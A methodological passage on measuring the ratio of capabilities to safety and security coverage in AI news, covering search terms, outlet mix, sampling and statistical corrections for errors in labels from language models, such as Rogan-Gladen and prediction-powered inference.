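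Broad search terms bring in more irrelevant articles. In *Landscape of Large Language Models in Global English News*, Xian, Li and colleagues searched ProQuest for "large language model" and the names of popular models. They found 38,199 articles, some about palms, because one of Google's models was called PaLM. They kept only English articles, removed duplicates and required each model's name to appear with its maker's, which left 24,827. Requiring the maker's name excludes articles about palms, but it can also exclude relevant ones, such as a story about a pupil who cheated with ChatGPT that never mentions OpenAI.

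A relevance filter can select articles by what they are about. Piper and Pearman kept only articles with AI among their three central topics. This filter performed best of the four they tested against 100 hand-labelled articles. The others included counting mentions of AI and checking whether it came up in the first five sentences.

Strict filters probably raise the coverage ratio. A story about a new model would easily pass Piper and Pearman's filter. A story about criminals who used a cloned voice to rob a bank's customers is security coverage, but its topics might be fraud, banking and telephone scams, in which case the filter would exclude it. Researchers should therefore test a filter on each class separately, because a good overall score can hide poor results for security.

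Some studies search only headlines. This produces a smaller corpus, mostly of articles about AI, but it misses articles such as one headlined "Hospital apologises after wrong doses" in which software chose the doses. Xian and colleagues grouped articles by their main text because it held more information than the titles. A reasonable compromise is to search the full text and then use the headline and opening paragraphs to help judge relevance.

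### An early attempt: CSET's *Contending Frames*

*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), was one of the larger early studies to count AI news with search strings. It measured how often the US press used four ways of talking about AI, such as describing it as a race. The team had annotated 10,000 LexisNexis articles by hand for an earlier study, and they drew on that work to write search strings that could find the same kind of language automatically.

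The queries covered 7.9 million English-language articles that 325 US sources published from 2012 to 2020. Of these, 125,567 mentioned AI, and 3,207 of those (2.6%) used at least one of the four frames.

| Frame | Idea | Examples of search terms | Uses, 2012–2020 | Uses in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | AI development is a race | "arms race", "rivalry" | 1,702 | 728 |
| World Without Work | AI replaces human labour | "mass joblessness", "jobs eliminated" | 688 | 301 |
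| Economic Gold Rush | AI creates enormous wealth | "AI revolution", "golden opportunity" | 670 | 337 |
| Killer Robots | Weapons choose their own targets | "autonomous weapons", "existential risk" | 480 | 96 |

The uses of the frames add up to more than 3,207 because some articles contained two or more frames. As a share of AI articles, the Killer Robots frame peaked in 2015 and the Economic Gold Rush frame in 2018. Imbrie and colleagues concluded that coverage focused first on threats and only later on opportunities.

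None of the frames corresponds to capabilities or safety coverage. Because "existential risk" was a search term for the Killer Robots frame, the query could count an article about losing control of AI as one about weapons. The closest frame to safety was "House of Cards", in which AI systems are brittle and fail in unfamiliar situations, but the team only suggested it for future work.

The queries also missed articles that expressed a frame in other words. For Competition, a term such as "rivalry" had to appear within 20 characters of a mention of AI, so an article that described the contest over several sentences could be missed. To check, the team read 250 of the AI articles and found six (2.4%) that the queries had wrongly left out. At that rate, the queries would have missed about 2,900 of the roughly 122,000 articles without a detected frame, nearly as many as they found, and the true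 share would be about 4.9% instead of 2.6%. Because the sample was small, the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 1,000 to 6,000.

Search terms that are too broad return irrelevant articles. The team left "terminator" out of the Killer Robots query because it produced too many false hits, although the word appeared in 71 articles that used the frame. They did not report how many of the 3,207 articles were false hits.

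The mix of outlets was unusual too. Three press-release services, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, supplied about 43% of the AI articles, while the *New York Times* supplied 3%. The *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post*, *MIT Technology Review* and *The Verge* were absent because LexisNexis did not include them. Going by the study's percentages, about 56,000 of the AI articles, over two-fifths of the nine-year total, came from 2020 alone. Some of the increase in 2020 may be due to changes in the database, because the team included outlets that appeared only in that year and did not adjust for changes in available sources. They say their main conclusions hold either way.

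### The mix of outlets

CSET's figures show how much the balance of coverage can differ between sources. PR Newswire used the Economic Gold Rush frame 208 times and the Killer Robots frame 27 times, or about 8 to 1. The *New York Times* used them 7 and 121 times, or about 1 to 17. A figure that combines sources therefore depends mostly on how many articles each one contributes.

The same thing happens with capabilities and safety. Here are three invented groups of 1,000 AI articles each, with the remaining articles on other topics:

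| Group | Capabilities | Safety and security | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| General news | 300 | 100 | 3 to 1 |
| AI trade press | 700 | 50 | 14 to 1 |
| Cybersecurity trade press | 150 | 600 | 1 to 4 |
| All three | 1,150 | 750 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Without the cybersecurity press | 1,000 | 150 | 6.7 to 1 |

Leaving out the cybersecurity press more than quadruples the ratio. Either choice is defensible, because cybersecurity publications do serious reporting on attacks that use AI but few members of the public read them. The pooled ratio of 1.5 to 1 doesn't describe any of the three groups, so a study that includes trade press should publish a ratio for each group and explain what the total is meant to measure.

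A change in the mix of outlets can also create a false trend. If a database covered only general news and the AI trade press in its first year, and added the cybersecurity press in its second, the ratio would fall from 6.7 to 1.5 without any outlet changing its coverage.

A study of journalism should leave out press releases. Xian and colleagues' corpus had 1,921 items from PR Newswire and 1,155 from Business Wire, but only 128 from the *New York Times*. Companies write press releases mainly to promote what their products can do, so including them is likely to raise the ratio. They are still useful for studying what companies want people to hear.

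### Events, articles and copies

Suppose there are 50 AI product launches in a year, with 20 articles about each, and five serious incidents, with 100 articles about each. The ratio of launches to incidents is 10 to 1 if we count news events (50 to 5), but 2 to 1 if we count articles (1,000 to 500).

Both figures are correct. The article count better measures how much of each subject readers could encounter, so it suits research on agenda-setting. The event count measures how many separate events made the news, and comparing the two counts shows that incidents received, on average, five times as much coverage as launches. Anyone who quotes only one of the ratios should say which it is.

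To count events, researchers have to group articles that describe the same event, as the OECD monitor does automatically, and grouping errors change the total. They also have to set a minimum size for an event. Carragher and Carley ignored events that fewer than three active outlets covered. For AI news, that would probably remove more minor product launches than serious incidents, and so lower the event ratio. One real event can generate many rows in GDELT's "event" data, so *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* counted distinct web addresses instead of rows.

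A related problem is that dozens of newspapers may publish the same report from a news agency, such as the Associated Press, with few or no changes. If 80 of the 100 articles about each incident were copies of one agency report and the other 20 were all different, each incident would have only 21 distinct texts. Counting distinct texts would give a ratio of 1,000 to 105, or about 9.5 to 1, which is close to the event ratio. Keeping the copies makes sense in a study of what readers see, since each newspaper has its own readers, but removing them is better in a study of how much original reporting each subject receives.

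Standard clean-up steps don't necessarily remove copies of wire stories. Media Cloud identifies a story by its web address, so the same report on 80 sites counts as 80 stories. Xian and colleagues looked for duplicates by title, content and publisher, which may also miss copies in different newspapers. To find these copies, researchers can compare the articles' texts, allowing for small edits and new headlines.

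Articles can also be related without being copies. Carragher and Carley studied 1,364 US news websites and found that the events covered by two sites with the same owner overlapped about 20 times as much as chance would predict. Thirty articles from one newspaper chain may therefore reflect far fewer than 30 independent decisions that a story was important.

### Audience and prominence

A plain count gives an article on a small trade website the same weight as one in a national newspaper. An outlet that publishes more articles does not necessarily reach more people. Among the 100 largest sources in GDELT, Kwak and An found almost no correlation between the number of articles a source published and its website's traffic rank. In both databases they studied, the top tenth of sources supplied nearly 80% of the articles, so a few prolific websites can dominate a count even if hardly anyone reads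 them.

One solution is to multiply each outlet's articles by a weight for its audience before adding them up:

weighted ratio = sum of (weight × capabilities articles) ÷ sum of (weight × safety and security articles)

If general news has 20 times the audience of each trade group in the example with three groups of outlets, the weighted counts are 6,850 and 2,650. The ratio is 2.6 to 1, compared with 1.5 to 1 unweighted. This is close to the 3 to 1 ratio in general news, and the cybersecurity press has much less influence on it. The weights are only estimates, though, and they describe whole outlets. A site with millions of visitors may have had very few readers for a particular article.

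An article's prominence depends on where it appears. McCombs and Shaw counted prominent and minor items separately in 1968, and GDELT made a similar count possible for online news by recording, every hour, the links on about 50,000 news homepages and their positions on the page. But according to Carragher and Carley, GDELT seems to have stopped maintaining this record in October 2025, so it is no longer reliable for current AI news. Researchers can instead save the homepages of a small group of outlets and report a separate ratio for the stories that appear there.

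### Choosing days

Reading every article for a year takes a lot of work, so researchers often sample certain days. Weekends can distort the result. In Kwak and An's ten days of data, GDELT's three smallest totals all fell on a Saturday or Sunday. If companies announce products mainly on working days, a sample with too many weekends will contain too little capabilities coverage. To avoid this, researchers often use a "constructed week", made up of one randomly chosen Monday, one randomly chosen Tuesday and so on.

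This doesn't solve the problem of rare events. Suppose that in the year with 50 launches and five incidents, all the articles about each event appear on a single day. A researcher who reads one day in ten, chosen at random, will catch about five launches, or 100 articles. There is a 59% chance (0.9 to the fifth power) that the sample will miss all five incidents, leaving no ratio to calculate. If it catches one, the ratio of launch articles to incident articles will be about 1 to 1, when the true ratio is 2 to 1.

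Sampling articles works much better than sampling days. If the researcher collects the whole year's articles and reads a random tenth, the sample will contain about 100 on launches and 50 on incidents, and the ratio will usually fall between 1.5 and 2.8 to 1.

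## How do labelling errors change the ratio, and can they be corrected?

Researchers have to label thousands of articles, and every method of doing so produces mistakes. For a rare class such as safety and security coverage, these mistakes usually don't cancel out, because many more articles could be wrongly included than wrongly left out.

### Four ways to label articles

Hand labelling is the oldest method, and researchers judge the others by how well they match careful human labels. It is slow, which limits most studies to a few thousand articles.

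A dictionary is a list of words or phrases that place an article in a class, like the search strings in CSET's *Contending Frames*. It is cheap and gives the same result every time, but it ignores context. A trained classifier is a program that learns from hand-labelled examples which words go with which class. A large language model needs no examples, only the article and written instructions for labelling it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the image-sharing site Pinterest cut labelling time by a factor of about 15 and costs by a factor of more than 10 when it replaced human reviewers with a model.

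The choice of method can change the result a lot. In *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025) analysed AI news from eight American, British, German and Swiss newspapers both by hand and by computer. Eleven trained coders identified the frames in 1,588 articles from November 2020 to November 2022. The automated analysis used a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, to produce 100 topics. Two of the researchers matched each topic to a frame using its 15 most representative words.

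| | By hand | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Progress frame | 35.5% | 29.6% |
| Scientific and technical uncertainty frame | 16% | 8.3% |
| Progress frames for each uncertainty frame | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Politicians' share of voices | 3.2% | 32.8% |
| Journalists' share of voices | 62.6% | 14.6% |

Both methods ranked the progress frame first, but the ratio of progress to uncertainty was about 60% higher in the automated analysis than in the coders' results. The coders counted frames, while the topic model estimated how prominent each one was. This is a ratio of two classes of AI news, though not a coverage ratio.

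The results for voices differ more because the software counted people whom an article named as the subject of a sentence, even if they were not speaking. Articles give politicians' names and titles but usually don't name the journalist who interprets the story. On tone, the coders found mostly favourable positions within the progress frame, while the software found mostly unfavourable ones. Zai and colleagues attribute this to the software relying on word combinations without their context. Current language models handle context far better, so these gaps don't indicate how they would perform.

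### Counting the errors

In year one of the example with 10,000 AI articles, 4,000 were capabilities coverage and 800 were safety and security coverage, a ratio of 5 to 1. Suppose that a language model decides whether each article is safety or security coverage. A confusion matrix compares its labels with the true ones:

| | Truly safety or security | Truly something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
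| Flagged | 640 | 460 | 1,100 |
| Not flagged | 160 | 8,740 | 8,900 |
| Total | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |

Three proportions describe the model's performance:

- sensitivity = 640 ÷ 800 = 0.80, the proportion of safety and security articles that it finds (the same quantity as recall)
- specificity = 8,740 ÷ 9,200 = 0.95, the proportion of other articles that it correctly leaves out
- precision = 640 ÷ 1,100 = 0.58, the proportion of flagged articles that belong in the class

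If the sensitivity for capabilities is 0.85 and the specificity is 0.90, the model finds 3,400 of the 4,000 capabilities articles and wrongly adds 600 of the other 6,000, for a total of 4,000. The measured ratio is 4,000 to 1,100, or 3.6 to 1, although the true ratio is 5 to 1.

Overall accuracy would not reveal the problem. The model labels 93.8% of the articles correctly on the safety and security question, but a program that never flagged anything would score 92%. The same thing happened in a real test reported in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023), where the language model GPT-3 was 90% accurate at identifying US Congress bills about the economy. Only a tenth of the bills were about the economy, so answering "no" every time would have been just as accurate.

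For a rare class, specificity matters more than sensitivity. If the model's specificity for safety and security rose from 0.95 to 0.98, it would flag 824 articles and the measured ratio would be 4.9 to 1. If its sensitivity rose from 0.80 to 0.90 instead, the ratio would fall to 3.4 to 1, further from the true value, because the model would find more true articles but still flag as many false ones. The effect is even stronger for very rare classes. Dobi and colleagues point out that when only 0.1% of items belong to a class, a false positive rate (1 − specificity) of 0.1% makes about half of the flagged items wrong.

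Errors can also push the ratio up. A search for "AI safety" does this because it misses most of the relevant articles. A dictionary with a sensitivity of 0.30 and a specificity of 0.995 would flag only 286 articles, giving a ratio of 14 to 1. Two teams could therefore report ratios of 3.6 to 1 and 14 to 1 from the same corpus and the same codebook.

### When errors cancel out

In the example, the total for capabilities was exactly right only because the model missed 600 articles and wrongly added another 600. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) reports a real case. A model called Zephyr labelled 43.0% of a set of tweets as hateful, which was the true share, even though it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others.

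This balance holds only while the true share stays the same. If capabilities coverage fell from 40% to 20% of AI news, the model in the example would label 25% of AI news as capabilities coverage, even with the same error rates. A researcher who had checked only the total in the first year would think the method was accurate and would underestimate the fall.

*The Media Bias Detector* (Haider, Tohidi and colleagues, 2026) relies partly on labelling errors cancelling out. The system it describes records the homepages of major news publishers five times a day and uses GPT-4o to label the most prominent articles. For 2024, it covered more than 140,000 articles from ten publishers. It sorts each article into one of 33 topics but does not measure a coverage ratio for AI.

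Three people independently labelled 512 articles to test the model's topic labels. The model agreed with them about as much as they agreed with each other. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, averaged 0.649 between a person and the model and 0.668 between two people, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Most of the model's apparent mistakes were on articles that fitted two topics, such as foreign policy and war.

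This is good evidence that GPT-4o can replace an average coder for this task, but weaker evidence that the totals are right. The sample was spread as evenly as possible over the topics, so each has about 15 articles, too few to estimate sensitivity and specificity for any one topic. Haider and colleagues argue that random misclassifications have less effect when researchers add up hundreds or thousands of articles. This is true when errors are equally common in both directions. In the worked example, 460 articles are wrongly included in the safety and security class and only 160 are wrongly left out, and a larger corpus would have the same imbalance.

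### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If researchers know a model's sensitivity and specificity, they can work backwards from the share it reports to the true one. The reported share has two parts, the true articles found and the false ones added:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to labels from language models:

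true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the model flagged 11% of articles as safety and security coverage and 40% as capabilities coverage. The corrected shares are:

- safety and security: (0.11 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.06 ÷ 0.75 = 8%
- capabilities: (0.40 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.85 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.30 ÷ 0.75 = 40%

The ratio is 5 to 1 again. The correction repairs only the totals, and nobody can tell from it which 460 articles were wrong.

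The correction can also repair trends. In year two of the example, the true ratio rose to 6 to 1. With the same error rates, the model would label 8,300 articles as capabilities and 2,050 as safety and security, a ratio of 4.0 to 1. The measured ratio would rise by 11%, while the true one rose by 20%. Errors can therefore distort a comparison between years even when the error rates stay constant, but the correction recovers both true ratios exactly.

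The formula fails if sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because the model's labels contain no information. It can also give impossible answers. If the model flagged only 4% of articles and the researchers believed its specificity was 0.95, the corrected share would be −1.3%. This suggests that their specificity figure is wrong for the corpus, or that the true share is close to zero.

As a rule of thumb, Dobi and colleagues apply the correction when the false positive rate is at least about a tenth of the measured share. In the example, the false positive rate is 0.05 against a measured share of 0.11 for safety and security, and 0.10 against 0.40 for capabilities, so both classes need correcting.

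### When the error rates change

The correction depends on accurate error rates. Suppose the specificity for safety and security was really 0.93, but the researchers still used 0.95. The model would flag 1,284 articles, 644 of them wrongly. The corrected share would be 10.5% instead of the true 8%, and the ratio would be 3.8 to 1 instead of 5 to 1.

A change in error rates partway through a study is worse, because it can reverse a trend. If the specificity was 0.95 in year one and 0.93 in year two, the corrected ratio would fall from 5 to 4.4 while the true ratio rose from 5 to 6. This could happen if a company updated its model, or if a new kind of story became common, such as reports on coding models that mention hackers in passing. Researchers who use commercial models may not be able to avoid such changes. Haider and colleagues note that their model could become unavailable, and that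 replacing it would affect the consistency of their data.

Error rates may also differ between outlets. In the invented groups of 1,000 AI articles, general news has 100 on safety and security and the AI trade press has 50. Suppose sensitivity is 0.80 for both, but specificity is 0.97 for general news and 0.93 for the trade press, where technical articles often mention safety tests. The model would flag about 107 articles in each group. If the researchers corrected both counts using an average specificity of 0.95, they would estimate about 75 safety and security articles in each group and miss that general news had twice as many.

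Researchers therefore have to measure the error rates again for each period and type of outlet, which takes a lot of hand labelling. A random sample of 500 articles would contain about 460 that are not safety or security coverage. If the model labelled 95% of those correctly, the 95% interval for its specificity would run from about 0.93 to 0.97, so the sample could not distinguish the example's two values, 0.95 and 0.93. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 2,200 articles that are not safety or security coverage from each period.

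Checking only the articles that the model flagged takes fewer labels. The same fall in specificity would lower precision from 58% to 50%, and labelling about 560 flagged articles from each period would be enough to detect this. But precision also falls when the class becomes rarer. In year two it would drop to 55% with no change in the model, so a fall in precision is a reason to investigate further.

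Dobi and colleagues estimate labelling error rates from recent items drawn in the same way as the items they are measuring. After a sudden rise, they relabel the same items and send the most influential ones to experts before accepting that the rise is real.

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected a difference between two sets of results using error rates from a separate audit of 288 items. The corrected difference could plausibly be anything from 15 percentage points in one direction to 20 in the other. Auditing more items would have narrowed this range, but the result would still have depended on the assumption that the audit's error rates held for the items of interest.

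### How many articles to label by hand

A small research team might avoid machine labels and read a random sample of articles instead. Suppose it labels 500 articles and finds 200 on capabilities and 40 on safety and security. The ratio is 5 to 1, but another random sample would have given a somewhat different ratio.

Researchers usually calculate the interval for a ratio on a logarithmic scale, because a ratio can't fall below zero but has no upper limit. If C and S are the two counts in the sample and no article is in both classes, then:

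95% interval for ln(ratio) = ln(C ÷ S) ± 1.96 × √(1 ÷ C + 1 ÷ S)

Here the square root is √(1 ÷ 200 + 1 ÷ 40), or 0.173. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives 0.339, and converting that back from logarithms gives a factor of 1.40. The interval therefore runs from 5 ÷ 1.40 to 5 × 1.40, or about 3.6 to 7.0.

The 40 safety and security articles account for five-sixths of the uncertainty. Doubling the whole sample to 1,000 articles would narrow the interval to 3.9–6.4. The team would have to label about 6,300 articles to estimate the ratio to within about 10%.

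Comparing two years takes even more labelled articles. If a sample of 500 from the second year had 210 articles on capabilities and 35 on safety and security, its ratio would be 6 to 1. But the change from 5 to 6 could easily be chance, since the data would be consistent with anything from a fall of about a quarter to a near doubling. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 6, the team would need to label about 7,500 articles from each year.

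The interval covers only sampling error. It leaves out mistakes by the coders and any difference between the corpus and the news that people read.

### Combining hand and machine labels

Researchers can also have a model label the whole corpus and use a small hand-labelled sample to correct the total. A widely used version is prediction-powered inference, from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. It subtracts the model's average error, which they call the "rectifier", from the model's result:

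corrected share = machine share in the corpus − (machine share in the sample − hand share in the sample)

In the example, the model flags 11% of the corpus as safety and security coverage. In a random sample of 500 articles, it would flag about 55, 32 of them correctly, while the coders would find 40, or 8%. The rectifier is 11% − 8%, or 3 percentage points, and subtracting it from the model's 11% for the corpus gives a corrected share of 8%. The researchers don't need to estimate sensitivity and specificity separately or assume what kinds of mistakes the model makes.

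The method also gives an interval. With n hand-labelled articles and N machine-labelled ones, it is:

corrected share ± 1.96 × √(variance of the errors ÷ n + variance of the machine labels ÷ N)

An article's error is its machine label minus its hand label, where 1 means "safety or security" and 0 means anything else. Since N, the number of machine-labelled articles, is usually large, the width of the confidence interval depends mostly on how much the errors vary. An accurate model gives a narrow interval, but a poor one can give a wider interval than the hand labels alone would. *PPI++* (2023) reduces this risk by weighting the machine labels according to their quality.

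The next table shows the margin of error for the 8% share with 500 hand labels and 10,000 machine labels. It compares the model from the example with a better one.

| Method | Sensitivity 0.80, specificity 0.95 | Sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Hand labels only | ±2.4 points | ±2.4 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±2.9 points | ±1.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±2.3 points | ±1.3 points |
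| PPI++ with the best weight | ±1.8 points | ±1.2 points |

With the weaker model, 10,000 machine labels add almost no precision to an estimate from 500 hand labels unless the researchers weight them well, and the Rogan-Gladen correction makes the estimate less precise. With the better model, each of the three methods roughly halves the margin of error. Researchers would need about 1,500 to 2,000 hand labels to get the same margin of error without the model.

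The Rogan-Gladen margin in the table includes the uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity, which would be left out if they were treated as known. *AuAu* (2026), a test of authoritarian leanings in language models, uses the same correction under the name "adjusted count". It includes this uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples from both the main data and the hand-labelled data and recalculating the result each time.

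Design-based supervised learning, the method that Egami and colleagues propose, allows researchers to choose some kinds of article for hand labelling more often than others. Each article gets a corrected value:

corrected value = predicted label + (hand label − predicted label) ÷ probability of selection

The second part applies only to articles the researchers selected and is zero for the rest. The full method trains a second model on the hand-labelled articles to improve the predictions, but the formula also works with the original machine labels.

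For example, the researchers might hand-label 250 of the 1,100 flagged articles and 250 of the 8,900 others. Each labelled article then represents 4.4 articles in the first group or 35.6 in the second. They would find about 105 false positives in the first group, representing 460 articles, and four or five missed articles in the second, representing 160. The corrected total is 1,100 − 460 + 160, or 800. If they counted the labelled articles without weighting them, they would conclude that 30% of AI news was about safety and security, instead of 8%.

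Because each missed article counts as 35.6, finding two more by chance would add about 71 to the total. A sample of only flagged articles would be worse, because it could not reveal any missed articles. *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026) avoids that problem by estimating the true share of a class from a random sample and estimating precision from a separate, larger check of flagged texts. It then calculates the rest of the confusion matrix from these figures.

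Egami and colleagues tested their method on existing datasets, using 100 hand labels for each. In one set of 500 texts, a language model was 77.6% accurate at identifying misinformation. The share of misinformation calculated directly from its labels was off by 9 percentage points on average, and the 95% interval contained the true share less than 1% of the time. After correction, the average bias was about zero and the interval contained the true share 96% of the time. The typical error of the corrected estimate was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the hand labels alone. On a harder task, where the model was 60.8% accurate, adding the machine labels reduced the typical error only from 5.0 points to 4.9.

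The method's guarantee requires every article to have a known, non-zero chance of selection. It also requires the whole corpus to be available when researchers choose the sample. A team that hand-labelled articles from 2025 and then added machine-labelled ones from 2026 would lose the guarantee, for the same reason that old error rates can make the Rogan-Gladen correction inaccurate. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists free software packages for these methods.

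### The choice of model and prompt

Researchers who use language models also have to choose a model and write a prompt, and each combination makes different errors. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this leads to wrong conclusions. They had 18 models do 37 already human-labelled tasks from published social science, with at least five prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses with both the human and the machine labels.

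Most of these hypotheses were about whether a class of text was more common in one group than another, such as right-wing economic statements in Conservative and Labour manifestos. A claim that safety coverage makes up a larger share of AI news in one year than in another has the same form.

With GPT-4o, one of the best models in the study, the machine labels showed a statistically significant difference in 26% of cases where the human labels showed none. They missed 32% of the differences that the human labels showed, and reversed another 4%. When the direction was right, the size of the difference was still wrong by about 40% on average.

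Someone who chose the model and prompt to get a particular result could produce false findings much more often. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. For 68% of those with a real difference, at least one combination reversed it. Even with only the seven best models to choose from, a false difference was possible in about 70% of cases.

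These figures probably overstate the risk of wrong conclusions in a careful study today. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and error rates fell as models became more capable, from about 50% for the smallest to 31% for the best. Some of the errors are also minor, because a conclusion counts as wrong even if the result is just significant with human labels and just misses significance with machine labels. But errors were common even for results far from the significance threshold. The human labels were also unusually clean because Baumann and colleagues left out texts on which the annotators disagreed, and AI news contains many such articles.

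The risk of drawing a wrong conclusion from automated labels had no significant correlation with how well human coders agreed, so a high alpha for a codebook does not show that a model will apply it well. High accuracy did not rule out wrong conclusions either. On one task, some labels scored 0.93 out of 1 but led to wrong conclusions half the time.

Baumann and colleagues also tested ways of combining human and machine labels, including design-based supervised learning. Adding human labels to the machine ones left false positives at 30% to 38%. The statistical corrections greatly reduced false positives but missed many more real differences. With 1,000 human labels, using them alone worked best on average and led to wrong conclusions in about 20% of cases. This is consistent with the table of margins, where the weaker model's labels were of little use. A team measuring a coverage ratio should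 therefore calculate the interval from its human labels first, and use machine labels only if they make it clearly narrower.

To prevent cherry-picking, researchers can choose their models and prompts before seeing any results, and report the outcome for each. Piper and Pearman wrote eight versions of their prompt, picked one at random for each article and gave it to two models. The models' rankings of the most common moral keywords matched only loosely, scoring 0.32 for the top ten, where 1 means identical. For a coverage ratio, researchers could correct each model's result using that model's error rates. The corrected ratios should then agree, apart from chance differences, because they estimate the same quantity. If they don't, at least one model's error rates are wrong for that corpus.

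## How much AI news is about risk?

Published figures for the share of AI news about risk range from about 1% to 40%. The highest figures include every article that mentions a harm linked to AI, while the lowest include only news events in which AI contributed to actual harm. Other studies measure how positive the coverage is, or compare mentions of benefits with mentions of risks. A few of these results come close to a ratio of capabilities coverage to safety and security coverage, but each needs adjusting before it can be used as one.

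### Articles that mention a harm

The broadest count comes from *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). The researchers searched GDELT for English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 that contained any of 41 AI-related terms. They found about 1.2 million, of which 163,314 were from national news outlets with a published rating of their political leaning. They could collect the text of only 42,853 of these, because most of the others were behind paywalls or had gone offline. The final corpus came from 168 outlets in 27 countries.

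GPT-4o first classified each article by whether it described any effect of AI, good or bad, on people, organisations or society. It identified such effects in 32,439 articles (76%). It then listed the negative effects in those articles and found at least one in 16,312, or 38% of the whole corpus. In a related study of six countries, Allaham and colleagues used the same method on 31,252 articles from the same months and found negative effects in 12,385 (40%).

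Both figures are based on a loose definition of risk coverage. An article that covers a new phone and warns about privacy in one sentence counts as much as an investigation of a wrongful arrest. Articles that described a harm included about three negative effects on average, so the harm was often more than a passing remark. Still, a codebook that required an article to be mainly about harm would give a lower share, and the published counts don't show how much lower.

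The same counts allow a rough comparison between coverage of AI's harms and its benefits. In the 27-country corpus, 16,127 articles described effects of AI but no negative ones, so they presumably described only benefits. About as many articles described a harm. In the six-country corpus, 8,550 articles described effects but no negative ones, and 12,385 described a harm, a ratio of about 0.7 to 1. The ratios differ because GPT-4o found some effect of AI in 76% of articles in the 27-country corpus and 67% in the six-country corpus, although the share describing a harm was almost the same.

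Neither balance is a coverage ratio. A report that gives a model's test scores without mentioning any effect on anyone is capabilities coverage, but it would count as neither a benefit nor a risk. A story about a company's profits from AI might count as a benefit even if it hardly mentions what the technology can do.

### Which harms get the most coverage?

Allaham and colleagues published results for six types of risk in the 27-country corpus, each as a percentage of the articles with a harm. The last column of the table converts these into percentages of all AI articles.

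| Type of risk | Examples | Share of articles with a harm | Share of all AI articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, election manipulation | 50.6% | 19.3% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy, discrimination, copyright | 32.9% | 12.5% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance, mental health | 14.2% | 5.4% |
| Content safety | Child abuse images, violent content | 8.3% | 3.2% |
| Existential | Human extinction, loss of control | 7.2% | 2.8% |
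| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% | 0.7% |

An article can appear in several rows. Economic risks came up in about 25% of the articles that mentioned a harm, more than three times the share for existential risks.

The existential row is the closest measure of safety coverage, but it leaves out everyday failures, such as a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. Most of these belong to another category, "system and operational risks", which includes poor performance, unsafe behaviour and disrupted services. Allaham and colleagues reported only the categories in which GPT-4o found at least 70% of the cases that human coders had found, so they left this one out. The 2.8% is therefore probably well below the true share of articles that mention a safety problem.

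The model's labels were also much less reliable than the coders'. Two people agreed almost perfectly on 1,060 negative effects, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.97. The model's average F1 score against their labels was 0.60. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Allaham and colleagues judged most of the model's mismatches to be reasonable alternatives, but found about 15% of its labels to be plainly wrong. In some of the categories they kept, precision was only in the low to mid-60s as a percentage. This matters for the totals, because:

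measured count ÷ true count = recall ÷ precision

With a recall of 0.75 and a precision of 0.63, for example, the model would report 19% too many cases.

For the six-country study, Allaham and colleagues used the seven domains of the MIT risk list instead, and the model's average F1 score rose to 0.90 on a sample of 300 effects. The two most common domains were socioeconomic and environmental harms (including job losses) and malicious actors and misuse (including cyberattacks, fraud and disinformation). The percentages below are shares of each country's articles that mention a harm.

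| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental | Malicious actors and misuse |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% |

Misuse was the most common risk domain in four of the six countries. The domain covering safety, failures and limitations of AI systems was less common, with its highest shares in Israel (21.4%) and the United States (20.0%). Risks from how people interact with AI, such as relying on it too much, were the least common, at 9.3% overall.

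If about 40% of American AI articles mention a harm, as in the whole corpus, then these figures imply that about 8% mention a safety problem and 12% mention misuse. Some articles mention both, so the combined safety and security share is roughly 12% to 20%. It would be lower without disinformation and surveillance, which the misuse domain includes, and lower still if only articles mainly about safety or security counted.

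The same team, using news from the same months, put the share of AI articles about something like "AI safety" at about 3% if that means existential risk, and about 8% if it means failures and limitations of any kind.

Stories in the same category can also differ widely between outlets. Of the articles that mentioned a harm, 43.1% in right-leaning American outlets mentioned misuse, compared with 36.2% in left-leaning ones. This gap may not reflect greater interest in security, because some of the articles in right-leaning outlets accused the government of making AI "woke" or complained that AI models preferred left-leaning newspapers. The four-class codebook would put those under "neither". In the safety domain, left-leaning outlets tended to write about guardrails that users could easily break, while right-leaning ones wrote more about human extinction.

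### Counts of harmful events

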